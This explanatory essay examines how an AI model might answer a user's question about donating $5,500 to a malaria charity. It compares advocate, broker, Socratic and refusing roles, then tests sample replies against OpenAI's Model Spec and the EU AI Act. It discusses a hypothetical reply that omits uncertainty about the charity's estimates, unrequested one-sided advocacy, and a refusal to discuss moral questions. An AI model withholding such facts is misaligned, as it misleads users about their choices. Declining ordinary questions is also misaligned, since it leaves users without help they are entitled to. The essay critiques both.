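These are good objections to keeping arguments from people, but they don't support reply C. A rule against leaving out important facts requires the assistant to say more. Such a rule might reduce donations, but the assistant can explain what the roughness means, and anyone who still prefers to keep the money has decided knowing the relevant fact. So it makes sense to be much stricter about how an assistant argues than about which moral conclusions it may discuss.

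### Four roles for Dana's assistant

Dana's assistant could act as an **advocate** and make the strongest case for giving. She would see the argument without the hedging that can make a balanced answer hard to follow. But one good argument from a capable advocate is little evidence of what she ought to do. The role is safer if she asks for it, and safer still if she then asks for the opposite case. An assistant that takes this role for everyone without being asked causes the narrowing described above.

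An **honest broker** lays out the considerations on each side and lets Dana weigh them, as in reply A. This gives her most of what she needs with the least pressure. However, a broker can create false balance. If Dana had collected $5,500 for a hospital and asked whether she might keep it, giving both sides equal space would mislead her. And because the broker seems neutral, she may not wonder who chose the considerations.

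Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a third role in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their **Socratic questioner** helps people improve their own moral judgment through dialogue, instead of telling them what to conclude. It might ask Dana what she means by "matters equally", whether that belief commits her to treating strangers like family, and what she would have to give up. These questions give her a chance to mention her brother. They are also the best protection against deference, because they don't offer her a conclusion to adopt.

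But questions can steer people too, and Cohen includes leading questions in his list of manipulative methods. "Would you walk past a drowning child?" and "Who would suffer if you lost your job?" are both fair questions, but Dana may answer differently depending on which comes first. She also can't learn what a malaria net costs from questions alone. Making her guess is tiresome when the questioner knows the answer, so it has to supply facts as well. Many users will also want a reply they can read in a minute.

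An assistant gains the least by declining moral questions. It avoids spreading one company's moral views and can't give bad moral advice, but Dana is left with whatever she already thought. The refusal may also be paternalistic, depending on the company's reason for it. The assistant would at least owe her an explanation and a suggestion of where else to look.

Of the four roles, the honest broker seems the best default for Dana's question. An AI in that role can offer to switch to either of the first two alternatives by asking in one sentence whether she would like the strongest case for one side or some questions to think through. This would also tell her which role the AI was playing, so she could discount an advocate's arguments as she would a lawyer's.

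### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version says that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. That sentence doesn't define manipulation, so it won't settle a disagreement about reply B.

More specific rules work better. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override, so they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. These commitments would rule out a secret deal with a malaria charity.

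But the rules also discourage moralising. In one of the company's examples, someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification. By that standard, an assistant shouldn't bring up malaria when Dana only wants a budget.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new text says that a model may consider how a user would respond to relevant information or more thought, and may then "surface these considerations and help the user reflect" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. So an assistant that serves informed preferences can't put the gift in Dana's budget yet, even if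 it correctly predicts that she would choose to give after a month of reading.

Reply C clearly breaks the revised rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and the missing sentence was about uncertainty.

Reply B is honest, but it probably isn't the objective answer that the rules require by default, because Dana asked whether she ought to give and the reply argues for one side. Users can ask the model to take a side, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. The model remembers Dana's belief about children, which is relevant context, and the revised rules allow it to use memories to understand what people want, but that belief isn't a request for advocacy. Reply B would comply if it included the best argument against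 giving, or if Dana had asked for the case in favour.

If a charity built its own chatbot on OpenAI's models and explicitly asked for advocacy, reply B would be acceptable. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in hard cases. Reply B is one of those hard cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

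### What European law says

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright. Its rule on manipulation applies only when all of these are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
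3. They therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so regulators needn't prove that anyone wanted to distort a user's behaviour. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. Persuasion, as the guidelines describe it, is open about the system's aims and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people relevant, accurate information and helps them evaluate it.

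Reply B is well within the law. It comes close to the Commission's description of persuasion, and would come closer if the assistant told Dana why it chose that argument. Reply C doesn't fit the description, because it withholds relevant information, but it is probably legal too. Even if a court decided that the omission was deceptive and that Dana would otherwise have kept her money, significant harm would be hard to show, because she can spare $5,500 and the gift will probably save a life. The result might be different if a user gave away money they needed for rent.

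This gap may be deliberate. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks the law needs only a definition that roughly identifies the cases governments should regulate. A court could hardly examine every one-sided paragraph. But a test based on significant harm to particular people may miss harm spread thinly across many. The Act does mention harm to groups, so a regulator might have a case if an assistant sent reply C to a million people and the charity's estimates turned out to be far too high.
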